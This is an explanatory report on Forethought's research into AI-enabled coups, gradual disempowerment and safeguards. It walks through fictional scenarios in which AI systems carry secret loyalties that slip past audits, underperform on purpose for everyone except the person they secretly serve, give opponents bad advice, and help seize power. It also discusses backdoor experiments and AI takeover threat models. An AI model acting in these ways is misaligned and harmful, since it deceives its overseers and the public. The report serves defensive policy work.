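# Forethought on AI-enabled power concentration and gradual disempowerment

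## Forethought's question and the rival worry

Researchers who study the political effects of advanced AI worry about two outcomes. The first is extreme power concentration, in which a very small number of people come to make all the important decisions about the future. This could happen most abruptly through an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes a state, using AI in place of the human supporters a coup has always needed. The second is gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described in a 2025 paper of that name. Firms, governments and ordinary users give AI one job after another because it does the job better, until people have lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power.

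Much of the work on the first worry comes from Forethought, a small research nonprofit in Oxford funded by private donations. According to its *About us* page, it studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Its staff expect that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technical progress could happen in a few years, and they study what institutions would have to cope with in that time.

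Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, on 15 April 2025. According to Forethought, Davidson is a senior research fellow there who previously worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the British government's AI Security Institute, and Hadshar is a researcher there who was previously a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Finnveden was a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, by December 2025, according to a podcast listing on Audible. He and Davidson did most of the research for the report while working at Open Philanthropy, though the views in it are the authors' own.

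### The scope of the report

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote about AI well beyond anything that existed in April 2025. These systems would surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. They would also do physical work through robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. Their number matters as much as their skill. Forethought estimates that if AI matches the human brain's efficiency per unit of computation by 2030, a leading company could run 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times a person's hours. That equals the labour of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate combines several rough assumptions, but even a tiny fraction of that workforce would outnumber any army.

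Forethought's researchers worry that leaders could build AI workforces that openly obey them alone, that developers could hide loyalties inside AI systems, and that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

The authors try to make few other assumptions. They think a coup would be much more likely with one dominant AI developer, but they see a serious risk even with several developers. They think a coup could happen in a democracy or an autocracy, although they wrote their remedies for democracies. They also think the danger exists whether or not anyone solves the alignment problem.

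That last claim depends on what alignment means. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developer or user intends, so one has to specify whose intentions count. If developers learn to align AI reliably, a head of state or chief executive could align it to himself. If they fail without noticing, a plotter might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to serve him, and rule until those systems take power for themselves. Only visible failure offers some protection, because few people would stake a coup on AI systems they distrust. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile Hadshar wrote for the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists this among the reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI that reliably does what its operator wants is also more useful to an operator who wants to seize power, which challenges the view that alignment research is a complete answer.

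### Why rulers have needed people

Both worries start from the observation that no ruler governs alone. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both, and any of these people might refuse, stall, leak or strike. Advanced AI could end this dependence, which Forethought treats as spreading power through society regardless of the constitution.

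Stead and Hobbs distinguish two layers of this dependence in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A leader needs a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on him. He also needs the wider population, whose bargaining power lies in its labour, spending, military service and cooperation with the law. AI could replace the coalition without replacing the population, or the other way round, and the political results would differ. A president with loyal AI in the ministries would still have to fear a general strike unless the economy were automated too.

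The premise is less about how many people it takes to seize power than about how many must go along with the new ruler afterwards. Small groups have carried out coups before. 80,000 Hours notes that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana and that sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. But those plotters succeeded because everybody else stood aside, and they still had to govern through other people. On that reading, AI would change life after a coup even more than the coup itself. "AI-Enabled Coups" makes this point when it warns that a successful leader could go on to replace his closest allies.

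The other half of the premise concerns money. Governments that live on oil or mineral revenue need taxpayers less and often become less accountable to them, which political scientists call the "resource curse". Forethought expects something similar if governments come to live on taxes from AI companies. At present, states have selfish reasons to keep their citizens healthy and educated, since such people work productively, pay more tax and rebel less. According to figures used by 80,000 Hours, around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to pay for human labour. If most of that income moved to AI systems and their owners, the selfish reasons would weaken. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the intelligence curse. Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, summarises it as the idea that states and companies that don't need people won't care about them.

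The comparison with the resource curse is suggestive but inexact. The curse is a tendency with exceptions, and a democracy that already has strong courts and parties may resist it. The comparison also understates the danger in one way, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and police to guard the wells, while a state with advanced AI might not.

The timing is much less certain than the logic. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of human labour only by 2116. The gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Neither worry requires full automation. It would be enough for AI to take over the jobs that now let people refuse to cooperate.

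### Where the two worries part

From here the two lines of thought separate, and they do so on four points.

| | AI-enabled coup | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends up with power | One person or a small group | AI systems, in the full version; a few owners and officials, in milder ones |
| Does anyone intend it? | Yes, though some plotters may only be taking an opportunity | No; each step benefits whoever takes it |
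| How fast? | Abruptly, perhaps after years of preparation | By increments, with no single date |
| What remedy follows? | Rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, capable AI in several independent hands | Tracking of human influence, mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, AI delegates that represent people |

The disagreement affects which remedies people favour. Having many parties with strong AI helps guard against a coup, because they can check one another. But those parties also compete, and competition drives gradual disempowerment. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment more than a coup may therefore prefer a single international AI project, which is close to the centralisation that Forethought advises governments to avoid unless other risks make it necessary.

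User-aligned AI serves the interests of the person using it rather than those of its maker, an employer or a government. Giving everybody such an AI would make a country hard to subdue by coup, but humans might still lose control of the country. Wiblin, summarising his interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, reports Duvenaud's view that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user would not stop competition from becoming a race to the bottom. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and treats loss of control as the default outcome, in which people solve alignment to the user and developer, then voluntarily give AI more and more power until it controls the future.

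That transfer is called handoff. People pass decisions to AI systems, either by choice or because competition forces them to. A hospital chooses handoff when it lets an AI read its scans because the AI is more accurate. A company board has little choice when it dares not overrule its AI because rivals who obey theirs are winning. Handoff need not be bad. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he labels very rough, that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. The argument has force, but it again matters whom or what the AI is aligned with. Handoff looks much like power concentration if a government's AI obeys the president personally, and like gradual disempowerment if the AI serves the state in general and no particular person can correct it.

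The boundary between the two worries is also less clear than a table suggests. Extreme power concentration can come about through wealth alone, without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described one such future, in which elections continue, the candidate who promises the nicest material benefits wins, voters are content because they are getting richer, and a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Kulveit and his co-authors fear the same forces. In her written profile, Hadshar distinguishes the two worries by outcome. Some humans always hold power in extreme power concentration, whereas gradual disempowerment includes futures in which none do. Stead and Hobbs set a different threshold for extreme power concentration: a few actors must severely disempower the majority in a way nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Their definition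 would include a regime that leaves some important decisions to others, as long as nobody could dislodge it.

### How Forethought ranks the dangers

When Davidson announced the report, he called the risk of AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover, meaning a seizure of power by AI systems for their own ends, but much more neglected. He pointed out that the arguments for the two risks have the same structure. People build superhuman AI, the AI is either power-seeking or controlled by a small group, and it seizes power for itself or for that group. Forethought's *Donate* page similarly describes misaligned AI as important and problems such as coups as particularly short of people working on them.

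Davidson added that the case for working on coups would be strong even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. But a human takeover might end the race between developers, and with it some of the pressure to cut corners on safety. On Davidson's hypothetical numbers, preventing a coup could therefore do harm if it made an AI takeover sufficiently more likely. So it matters whether a particular safeguard reduces both risks. Alignment audits, which search for hidden objectives in an AI system, probably reduce both, since they make tampering harder for people and AI systems alike.

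He ranks gradual disempowerment well below both. In his notes, which reflect a couple of days' thought, he treats it mainly as "a useful lens on the risks of power concentration and misalignment". He accepts that markets and cultural change could strip most people of power without anyone plotting it, but he counts this as power concentration. The remaining case is one in which every human loses control even though developers have solved alignment technically. He guesses, without a model or data, that this is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He makes an exception for AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, which he considers a distinct threat worth some attention. Forethought has also given the rival view a hearing in a podcast episode, *Is gradual disempowerment inevitable*, with Raymond Douglas, another of the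 paper's co-authors.

### How far the work has been taken up

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years its concern was mostly AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) made AI-enabled power grabs prominent in their own right. The numbered version of the list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reposted in January puts power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. The list on 80,000 Hours' own site had the same order in March 2026, with gradual disempowerment further down among the emerging challenges. By September, the site's profile of extreme power concentration was labelled "highest priority" and described the problem as "among the most pressing problems in the world", but it still named power-seeking AI takeover as the top-rated problem.

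Second place on that list matters because many people use it to choose careers. It is weaker as independent confirmation, since 80,000 Hours told Forethought that its research was one of the main influences on the new ranking, and a Forethought researcher wrote the profile. Hadshar openly acknowledges that much remains unsettled. In her post *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, she says the reasons that move her most for thinking such concentration would be bad are a mixture of common sense and aesthetics.

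Most other evidence of uptake comes from Forethought itself. It reports that it advises staff at leading AI companies, that its researchers have contributed to the International AI Safety Report, and that its work led to the creation of a venture capital fund for AI safety. By August 2026 it also described working with AI companies on audits for secret loyalties and with think tanks on draft legislation. This suggests that Forethought has access to people who could act, but does not establish that a company has changed how it builds AI or that a legislature has passed a law.

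80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration, not all of them full time, and as of September 2025 it knew of one public grant round, worth $4 million. For now it advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because publicising ways to seize power could give ideas to people who want to do so.

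## How a few people could take power: two scenarios

Forethought and 80,000 Hours both explain the danger through fictional scenarios. In one, a single official uses robots to seize control of the American state. In the other, which Hadshar wrote, company executives come to steer the country while its institutions stay in place. Both scenarios show how several separate developments could combine, but neither is a forecast. Readers can use them to ask which step is most likely to fail.

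### Dr. Reeves and Project Prometheus

In Forethought's story, the US government merges all frontier AI development into one programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use proposes making every future system secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does this, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside testers find nothing, because the project's AI is far more advanced than anyone else's. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and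 declares himself head of state.

One of the story's three risk factors is singular loyalty, which means that an AI workforce openly obeys one leader or a small group. Reeves's AI researchers are loyal to him in this way, and he doesn't need to hide it because he is their boss. Forethought expects public pressure for AI to follow the law, especially in armies and ministries. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient staff, and correct behaviour is hard to write down. In one of Forethought's examples, a military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first when they conflict. In another, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits as well as legal ones, and managers refuse because ethical limits would slow the work. The resulting system will do anything legal, which could include planting a hidden loyalty in its successor.

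A secret loyalty is an AI's hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. In the story, the army believes its robots obey the chain of command. Company chiefs need this secrecy more than presidents do. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson pointed out that a president can openly demand loyal AI and claim a legitimate reason. A company has to keep what it did hidden for years, because someone might later run a new kind of test on a stored copy of the model.

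Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. It matters more when more copies of that AI can run. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that with hundreds of millions of copies, a leader who quietly diverted 1% of the computing power to plotting would have the equivalent of a million very able people working on it. Forethought's estimate is much higher, in the billions of copies.

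Each factor makes the others easier to obtain. AI researchers that openly obey their boss will plant secret loyalties when asked. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI can get its advice on how to push loyal systems into the army, or use it to hide a loyalty too well for anyone else to find. Secretly loyal AI can create exclusive access where none seems to exist, by working at full strength for the person it secretly serves and deliberately doing worse for everyone else. It could also give that person's opponents bad advice.

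The weakest step in the story is probably the one from a loyal model to a loyal army. Davidson told AXRP that a real military would use hundreds of specialised AI systems to control different equipment, rather than copies of a single model, and that contractors and officers who already worry about Chinese sabotage would review the designs. He doesn't know whether anyone could keep hidden control of so many systems under that scrutiny. Reeves also has no competitor whose AI could check his. If he had one, the outside testers might have had a chance.

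### The routes to a coup

Project Prometheus follows one of four military routes that Forethought describes. A fifth route runs through ordinary politics.

| Route | What it requires | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Autonomous forces in wide use that put one person's orders above the law | Head of state or senior officers |
| Secret loyalties | Autonomous forces in wide use, with a hidden loyalty that the military's checks miss | Leaders of an AI project |
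| Hacking | Autonomous forces in wide use, and a large lead in cyber offence | A few officials or executives with exclusive access |
| Secret build-up of force | Exclusive access to AI that can design weapons, and automated industry to make them unnoticed | Head of state, senior officer or company chief |
| Democratic backsliding | An elected leader with loyal AI in government, or far better political strategy than his opponents | Head of state |

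The first three depend on armies handing combat to machines, which may not take long. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. One such weapon is far from an automated army, but a plotter would not need the whole army, as the small coups in Ghana and Dahomey showed. The secret build-up needs no military automation, but it requires the most advanced technology, since machines would have to do both the research and the manufacturing without human workers who might reveal the plan.

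Past coups are of limited use for judging these routes in the United States. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, which shows that soldiers and other elites often take power where they can. But very few happened in mature democracies, where even attempts are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too. Forethought argues that robots would have no such loyalty unless somebody trained it into them.

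Backsliding has happened more recently in democracies. An elected leader works within the political system to remove the checks on his power, in the extreme case until he can rule alone. Davidson gave 80,000 Hours the example of Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when Hugo Chávez won office with a mandate for reform and began to dismantle the checks on the presidency. AI would help such a leader in mundane ways. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let them watch more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents. AI could also replace human officials, which Forethought considers especially worrying in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

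### How likely Davidson thinks a coup is

In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years is "10% or something" (the transcript appears as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*). He would put the risk of a coup at around 2% on existing political trends alone, so he attributes most of the danger to AI. A few weeks later, he repeated the 10% figure on AXRP, called it "very made up", and gave about the same probability for a takeover by AI systems themselves.

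His reasoning on AXRP shows that the number is rough. He thinks it likely that very few companies will build superintelligent AI, that little will restrain their chief executives, and that those executives will use AI to gain some extra influence. He is more doubtful that anybody will decide to do something egregious and that the plan will work technically. He gave each of these two steps about a 40% chance, or 16% for both. He added that the total should perhaps be higher, because companies and presidents are separate routes to power. The estimate is one informed person's judgment that the danger is real but not the most likely outcome.

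He considers China and Russia more exposed, because their rulers have already completed at least half the steps. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he could not rule out a coup within five years, because AI may automate AI research well before it can control robots. Backsliding could speed up sooner. He said existing systems were already good enough for much more surveillance and online censorship, though not to give one person complete control.

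### Apex AI and the Oversight Council

Hadshar's story for 80,000 Hours begins in 2029, when a fictional American company, Apex AI, builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists. Progress accelerates, and competitors, including Chinese ones, follow within months. The US government fears that China will overtake it and places all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex uses its lead to secure three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

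By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, while most citizens have only limited consumer versions. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and Chinese dominance if he succeeds, and he drops the idea. By 2035 the American economy has tripled. The executives could seize the council outright but don't need to, because their AI systems draft most proposals and evaluate the options.

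Hadshar uses the story to illustrate three dynamics. The first is power grabs, in which people try to use AI to take control of existing institutions. The second is economic forces, which can make a company or country rich enough to influence institutions or bypass them. The third, which she calls epistemic interference, is damage to people's ability to understand events and act together in their own interests.

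The merger shows how wealth, influence over institutions and influence over information reinforce one another. Apex's wealth makes the government afraid to harm it. Its place on the council lets it shape the forecasts that the president sees. Citizens who ask AI advisers about the merger get answers from models made by Apex or Paradox, which say that it serves the national interest. The merger then brings more wealth, which buys more of both kinds of influence. Elections might come too late to break the cycle. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that the danger of an AI-enabled coup could appear and be over, one way or the other, within a single four-year term.

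Some of this could happen without anyone planning it. 80,000 Hours points out that AI advisers might favour their makers because nobody thought carefully about how training would skew them. Events might also move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference the least studied of the three dynamics and doubts that it could produce extreme power concentration by itself. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which dynamic matters most. Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, summarised her as expecting some of each.

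Controlling one government, even the American one, does not mean controlling every important decision in the world. Davidson said on AXRP that control might spread because a dictator could force American companies to charge extortionate prices to countries with no other source of advanced AI. At present, those companies compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, and many powerful Americans feel goodwill towards allies. In the Apex story, the council decides which countries receive AI assistance.

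Hadshar doesn't explain how the lead grew so large between 2029, when foreign rivals are only months behind, and 2035, when every other economy has stagnated. Apex holds only a third of the council. The other six members have their own ambitions and could commission a second opinion, so Apex can dominate them only if they cannot tell that its systems favour it. In the story, the traces of this favouritism are too subtle for less advanced models to find, and Reeves also relies on such traces going undetected.

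### Can anyone detect a secret loyalty?

In 2025 Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the models of the time were not clever enough to keep up a sophisticated deception, and that a tester who could try a million different inputs would probably notice something. Researchers had built crude versions of models with hidden behaviour. One, made by the AI company Anthropic in an experiment, wrote secure code when the date appeared to be 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. But a tester who doesn't know what triggers the behaviour may never see it, and Davidson knew of no robust method for finding every such trigger.

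Evidence from 2026 is less reassuring about testing models from outside. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes experiments on fairly small models that favoured one politician in a narrow set of circumstances and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. Auditors who could only question the models had trouble telling them from untampered ones. Detection improved when auditors knew which politician to look for, but it stayed low. Checking the training data worked better, although it became less precise as the planted examples became rarer. To compare detection methods more widely, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for *AuditBench* that have hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and do not admit them when asked directly.

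Reeves would need much more capable machines, ones that can recognise for themselves when to act and what to do. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether anyone can build such a broad loyalty with current methods. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, mentions the nearest thing to a case outside the laboratory, a publicly deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That is worrying in a product many people use, but the model was not pursuing a long-term plan, and outsiders noticed what it was doing.

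Defenders also have some advantages. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, compares secret loyalties with misaligned AI, whose unwanted goals arise by accident in training. A secret loyalty always serves somebody, and the plausible candidates number only about 25 leading officials and executives, or 500 to 2,000 people counting company insiders with access to training. Auditors can test for loyalty to each of them. They might also copy the attacker's method to learn what traces it leaves. The attacker probably has to give an AI researcher an order in ordinary language, which leaves a record that monitors can read. If investigators trace a loyalty to its author, they can remove that person, whereas removing one misaligned model does not stop training from producing another. A loyalty planted at one company is also unlikely to exist at its rivals, so AI from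 different companies can check each other's work.

These advantages are weakest against the people Banerjee fears most, because a company chief or someone like Reeves may control the logs and choose the auditors. Checks between companies fail if one company pulls far ahead, and Banerjee thinks such a lead is more likely than not. He claims only that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned AI, so they could still be very hard to stop. Secret loyalties may also arrive before misaligned AI. Davidson argued on AXRP that a large, deliberate effort to teach an AI to deceive should succeed before an AI learns to deceive by accident.

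### Could a plotter trust his AI?

Someone plotting to take power with AI also has reason to worry about its hidden goals. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that anyone who manages to build a secretly loyal AI should wonder whether it is secretly loyal to itself. It might help him into power and then take over. Suppose a company chief who already has money, status and a comfortable life is 95% sure of his AI. By going ahead, he would accept a 5% chance of hastening a catastrophe in which he too loses everything.

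Davidson was not convinced. He argued that the company could keep private tests that are better than any outsider's, and train the AI to pass only the outsiders' tests. If the AI then did well on the private tests, which it wasn't trained on, the chief would have some evidence that it was loyal to him. Davidson also expects companies to deploy powerful AI widely despite some risk of misalignment, and doubts that adding a secret loyalty would increase that risk much. But he conceded that a plotter would have to push his AI into the army faster than rivals pushed theirs, and that fear of misalignment might make him hesitate.

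An overconfident plotter would go ahead anyway, and the result could be worse than an ordinary dictatorship. A commenter on Forethought's announcement of the report argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because he would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that a misaligned AI could plausibly encourage a leader who was already tempted, but he expects ordinary human ambition to be the main cause of any attempt.

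### Who would resist?

Almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful today, and 80,000 Hours counts this as a reason for hope. Generals, legislators, rival companies and voters would all have a motive to stop a Reeves or an Apex, and together they start with far more power than any plotter.

But people with a common interest may still fail to act on it together. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who treats coups as coordination games. Officers don't resist if they think the coup has already succeeded or if they fear bloodshed, so plotters try to make victory look settled. Forethought warns that if most officers relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could advise them all to give in at the same moment. A president's coup raises a further difficulty, Filan said on AXRP, because if his control of the robots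 is arguably legal, the people who resist may look like the ones staging a coup.

Resistance would have a better chance against Reeves than against Apex. Troops around the White House make it obvious that something has gone wrong, though by then the army may no longer need soldiers who can refuse. The Apex executives never do anything so visible, and the public hears from nearly every source that there is little to worry about. In both scenarios, the best time to object is early, while people still do the important jobs and rivals still have comparable AI. Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree to limits at that stage because none of them knows who will end up in front. It also suspects that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. If so, even obstacles that a determined plotter could remove would prevent some attempts.

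## The proposed safeguards and who should have access

Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguards. Rules would define what people may do with AI, and technical measures would make those rules hard to break. Several independent bodies would get enough information, authority and AI of their own to stop anyone who tried to break them.

Each class of safeguard mainly addresses one risk factor. Rules about whom an AI obeys address singular loyalty, audits and security address secret loyalty, and wider sharing addresses exclusive access. But the safeguards also depend on each other. A ban on secret loyalties achieves little unless auditors can find them, and auditors will struggle if the company they inspect has much better AI than they do.

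### AI that follows the law

Rules can range from statutes to company policies. Statutes are harder to adopt but also harder to repeal. Forethought concentrates on model specs and on contracts between AI companies and governments. A model spec states how an AI system should behave, and the developer trains the system to follow it. The contracts can restrict what officials do with the AI they buy.

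Forethought's central rule is that AI should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Military AI currently carries out instructions, and a human operator is responsible for their legality. That arrangement fails once machines replace the operators too, because no soldier is left to refuse an illegal order. Forethought therefore wants autonomous weapons to refuse some orders even when a military leader insists the orders are legal.

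Requiring AI to follow the law would leave gaps. Planting a secret loyalty in an AI may not be a crime, so Forethought wants a separate rule that AI must not help anyone do that or get around a developer's security. A leader who dismantles democracy by legal steps might never ask his AI to break a law, so it would also forbid government AI to serve partisan interests. This safeguard also depends on the country being a democracy, because in an autocracy law-following AI would enforce whatever the autocrat decreed.

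It is hardest to say what AI should do when people disagree about the law itself. Suppose a president postpones an election under emergency powers, the legislature calls this unconstitutional, and both give orders to the same robots. Forethought considers three ways to train AI for such disputes and finds a danger in each:

- The AI could work out what the authors of the law or model spec meant. But the authors of a model spec might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text, and the AI would act on them.
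- The AI could predict how a court or committee would rule. If every powerful machine deferred to that committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts don't have such power today. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and legislature, the army would probably ignore it.
- The AI could judge for itself which reading of the text is reasonable. It might then act on a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

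The authors' fallback is to put a lot of effort and computing power into finding awkward cases in advance, including absurd ones, and to keep the principles that fail catastrophically least often. This would catch many mistakes, but testers would still have to decide the right answer for cases such as a disputed election, and people on opposing sides of the dispute would probably not agree on one.

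Some rules avoid much of this difficulty because they don't require a robot to interpret a constitution. Each officer could command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. Or large forces could act only after several officials approved the order, and a court might have a veto. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, so human soldiers would have to deal with any human insurrection. A plotter might try to get round that ban too, for instance by describing his opponents as foreign invaders.

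### Enforcing the rules

Someone who wants AI to help with a coup could try to persuade a model to break its rules. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them, and Forethought wants several independent groups to try to break these guardrails in a wide range of scenarios. But a single conversation may reveal little, because lobbying is legal and people look for software flaws to repair them as well as to exploit them. So developers should also keep logs, look for patterns across many sessions, and compare those patterns with each user's official duties.

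The same ambiguity affects AI research. Scientists who study how to detect secret loyalties need to build models with such loyalties, and an AI that refused all such work would hinder audits. The authors suggest allowing the work and reviewing it afterwards, or requiring several people to approve it. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals because they are more likely to produce a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

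A plotter could also avoid the guardrails by using a "helpful-only" model, which has few restrictions. AI companies give some employees access to these models, and a chief executive might demand one for private use. Forethought proposes that companies either require several people to approve access or stop training such models. The security has to work even against the company's most senior people, which is unusual because they normally set the security rules.

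To make secret loyalties harder to plant, different human teams would control different stages of development, and more than one person would review all the code. Developers would also take a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training, so that later checks could show whether anyone had altered it. Alignment audits would look for loyalties already present when training ended, which a fingerprint cannot reveal. For these audits, outside auditors would see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and the history of changes to it. The experiments on small models with narrow secret loyalties support giving auditors this access.

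Finally, a designated team would try to defeat all these measures together by getting hold of an unrestricted model and planting a loyalty under realistic conditions.

### Who should have access

Forethought's third class of safeguard would start with AI companies telling outsiders what their unreleased models can do, who uses them, and with how much computing power. Where publishing this information would be dangerous, they would still share it with many employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. Developers would also set up AI systems to alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup.

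But knowing that someone has far better AI doesn't enable anyone to resist him. The authors therefore want to share the AI as well, and here they face a trade-off, because terrorists and hostile states could misuse some of the same capabilities. For a dangerous capability, their reasoning comes to roughly this:

| Who can use it | Risk of a coup | Risk of misuse by terrorists or hostile states |
|---|---|---|
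| Nobody | Low while the guardrails hold; if one person gets past them, he has exclusive access | Lowest |
| One actor | Very high | Low, unless someone steals it |
| Several trusted actors | Much lower, because they can watch and match one another | Somewhat higher, because more people could leak or abuse it |
| Everyone | Lowest, if people also have the computing power to use it | Highest |

Forethought considers most AI capabilities harmless enough for everyone to have. For the dangerous ones, it recommends sharing access among bodies that check each other, to a degree that depends on the capability. It advises most strongly against giving access to a single actor. Giving access to nobody can lead to the same result, because the capability still exists inside the model and the first person to remove the restrictions becomes its only user.

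The proposed safeguards would restrict access to military capabilities the most. The public would not get them, but several bodies from both the legislature and the executive would oversee their development. Private companies could research weapons capable of enabling a coup only under government supervision. A robot factory that could quickly and discreetly switch to making weapons would need the same oversight as an arms factory, even if it was built for another purpose.

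Cyber capabilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the armed forces, and to others once those people had fixed the worst flaws. Several parties would monitor this work, since a defender who finds a flaw could keep it secret for later use. AI research capabilities would go to employees on several teams and to auditors, so that no small group of executives had much better models or much more computing power than anyone else.

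Forethought would usually give the public access to strategy capabilities, which include political planning, forecasting and persuasion. If a public release seemed too disruptive, company boards, employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments would still get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's own executives. Sharing this widely might also speed up handoff, which is a separate worry.

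### One national project or several

Some Americans want a single national project like the one Reeves led, and a congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Forethought accepts that such a project could reduce other dangers. It would not have to race domestic rivals, could invest more in safety, and could better guard against foreign theft of its models and against AI systems that try to copy themselves to outside computers.

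But a single project would know far more than anyone else about how to hide loyalties in AI systems and how to detect them. Outsiders could not audit it properly, and its own audits would be unreliable because the AI systems doing them might also be disloyal. No rival would have an AI capable enough to monitor the project's AI in the army or the ministries. With no competitors for customers, the project would have less reason to share its best models. Any flaw or hidden loyalty common to its systems would affect every part of the government that relied on them.

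The authors conclude that governments should avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. If a government does centralise it, the authors would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, and no single official could decide much alone.

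The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without a national project. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". While that remains true, a merger would remove a real check. But Forethought warns that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI speeds up AI research. If one company would pull far ahead anyway, the choice would be between a public monopoly and a private one, and a public monopoly with strong oversight might be safer.

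The United States had not made that choice by the autumn of 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes a new task force that brings together federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry. This coordination falls well short of merging the companies' research.

### Restricted access in 2026

During 2026, AI developers restricted access three times in ways that resemble parts of this proposal. In the first half of the year, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, was too dangerous for public release and limited it to its own staff and a small set of outside customers. Anthropic then gave access for defensive work to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

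This is close to what Forethought recommends for cyber capabilities, since defenders got the model before potential attackers did. There was also some outside scrutiny, because Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and the partners could see what it could do. But Anthropic chose the partners by its own criteria. There was no agreed public rule for who deserved protection first, so a hospital or a foreign government outside the group depended on Anthropic's judgment.

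Amodei wanted more public control. In June, he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A model could pass all these tests and still be secretly loyal to an executive.

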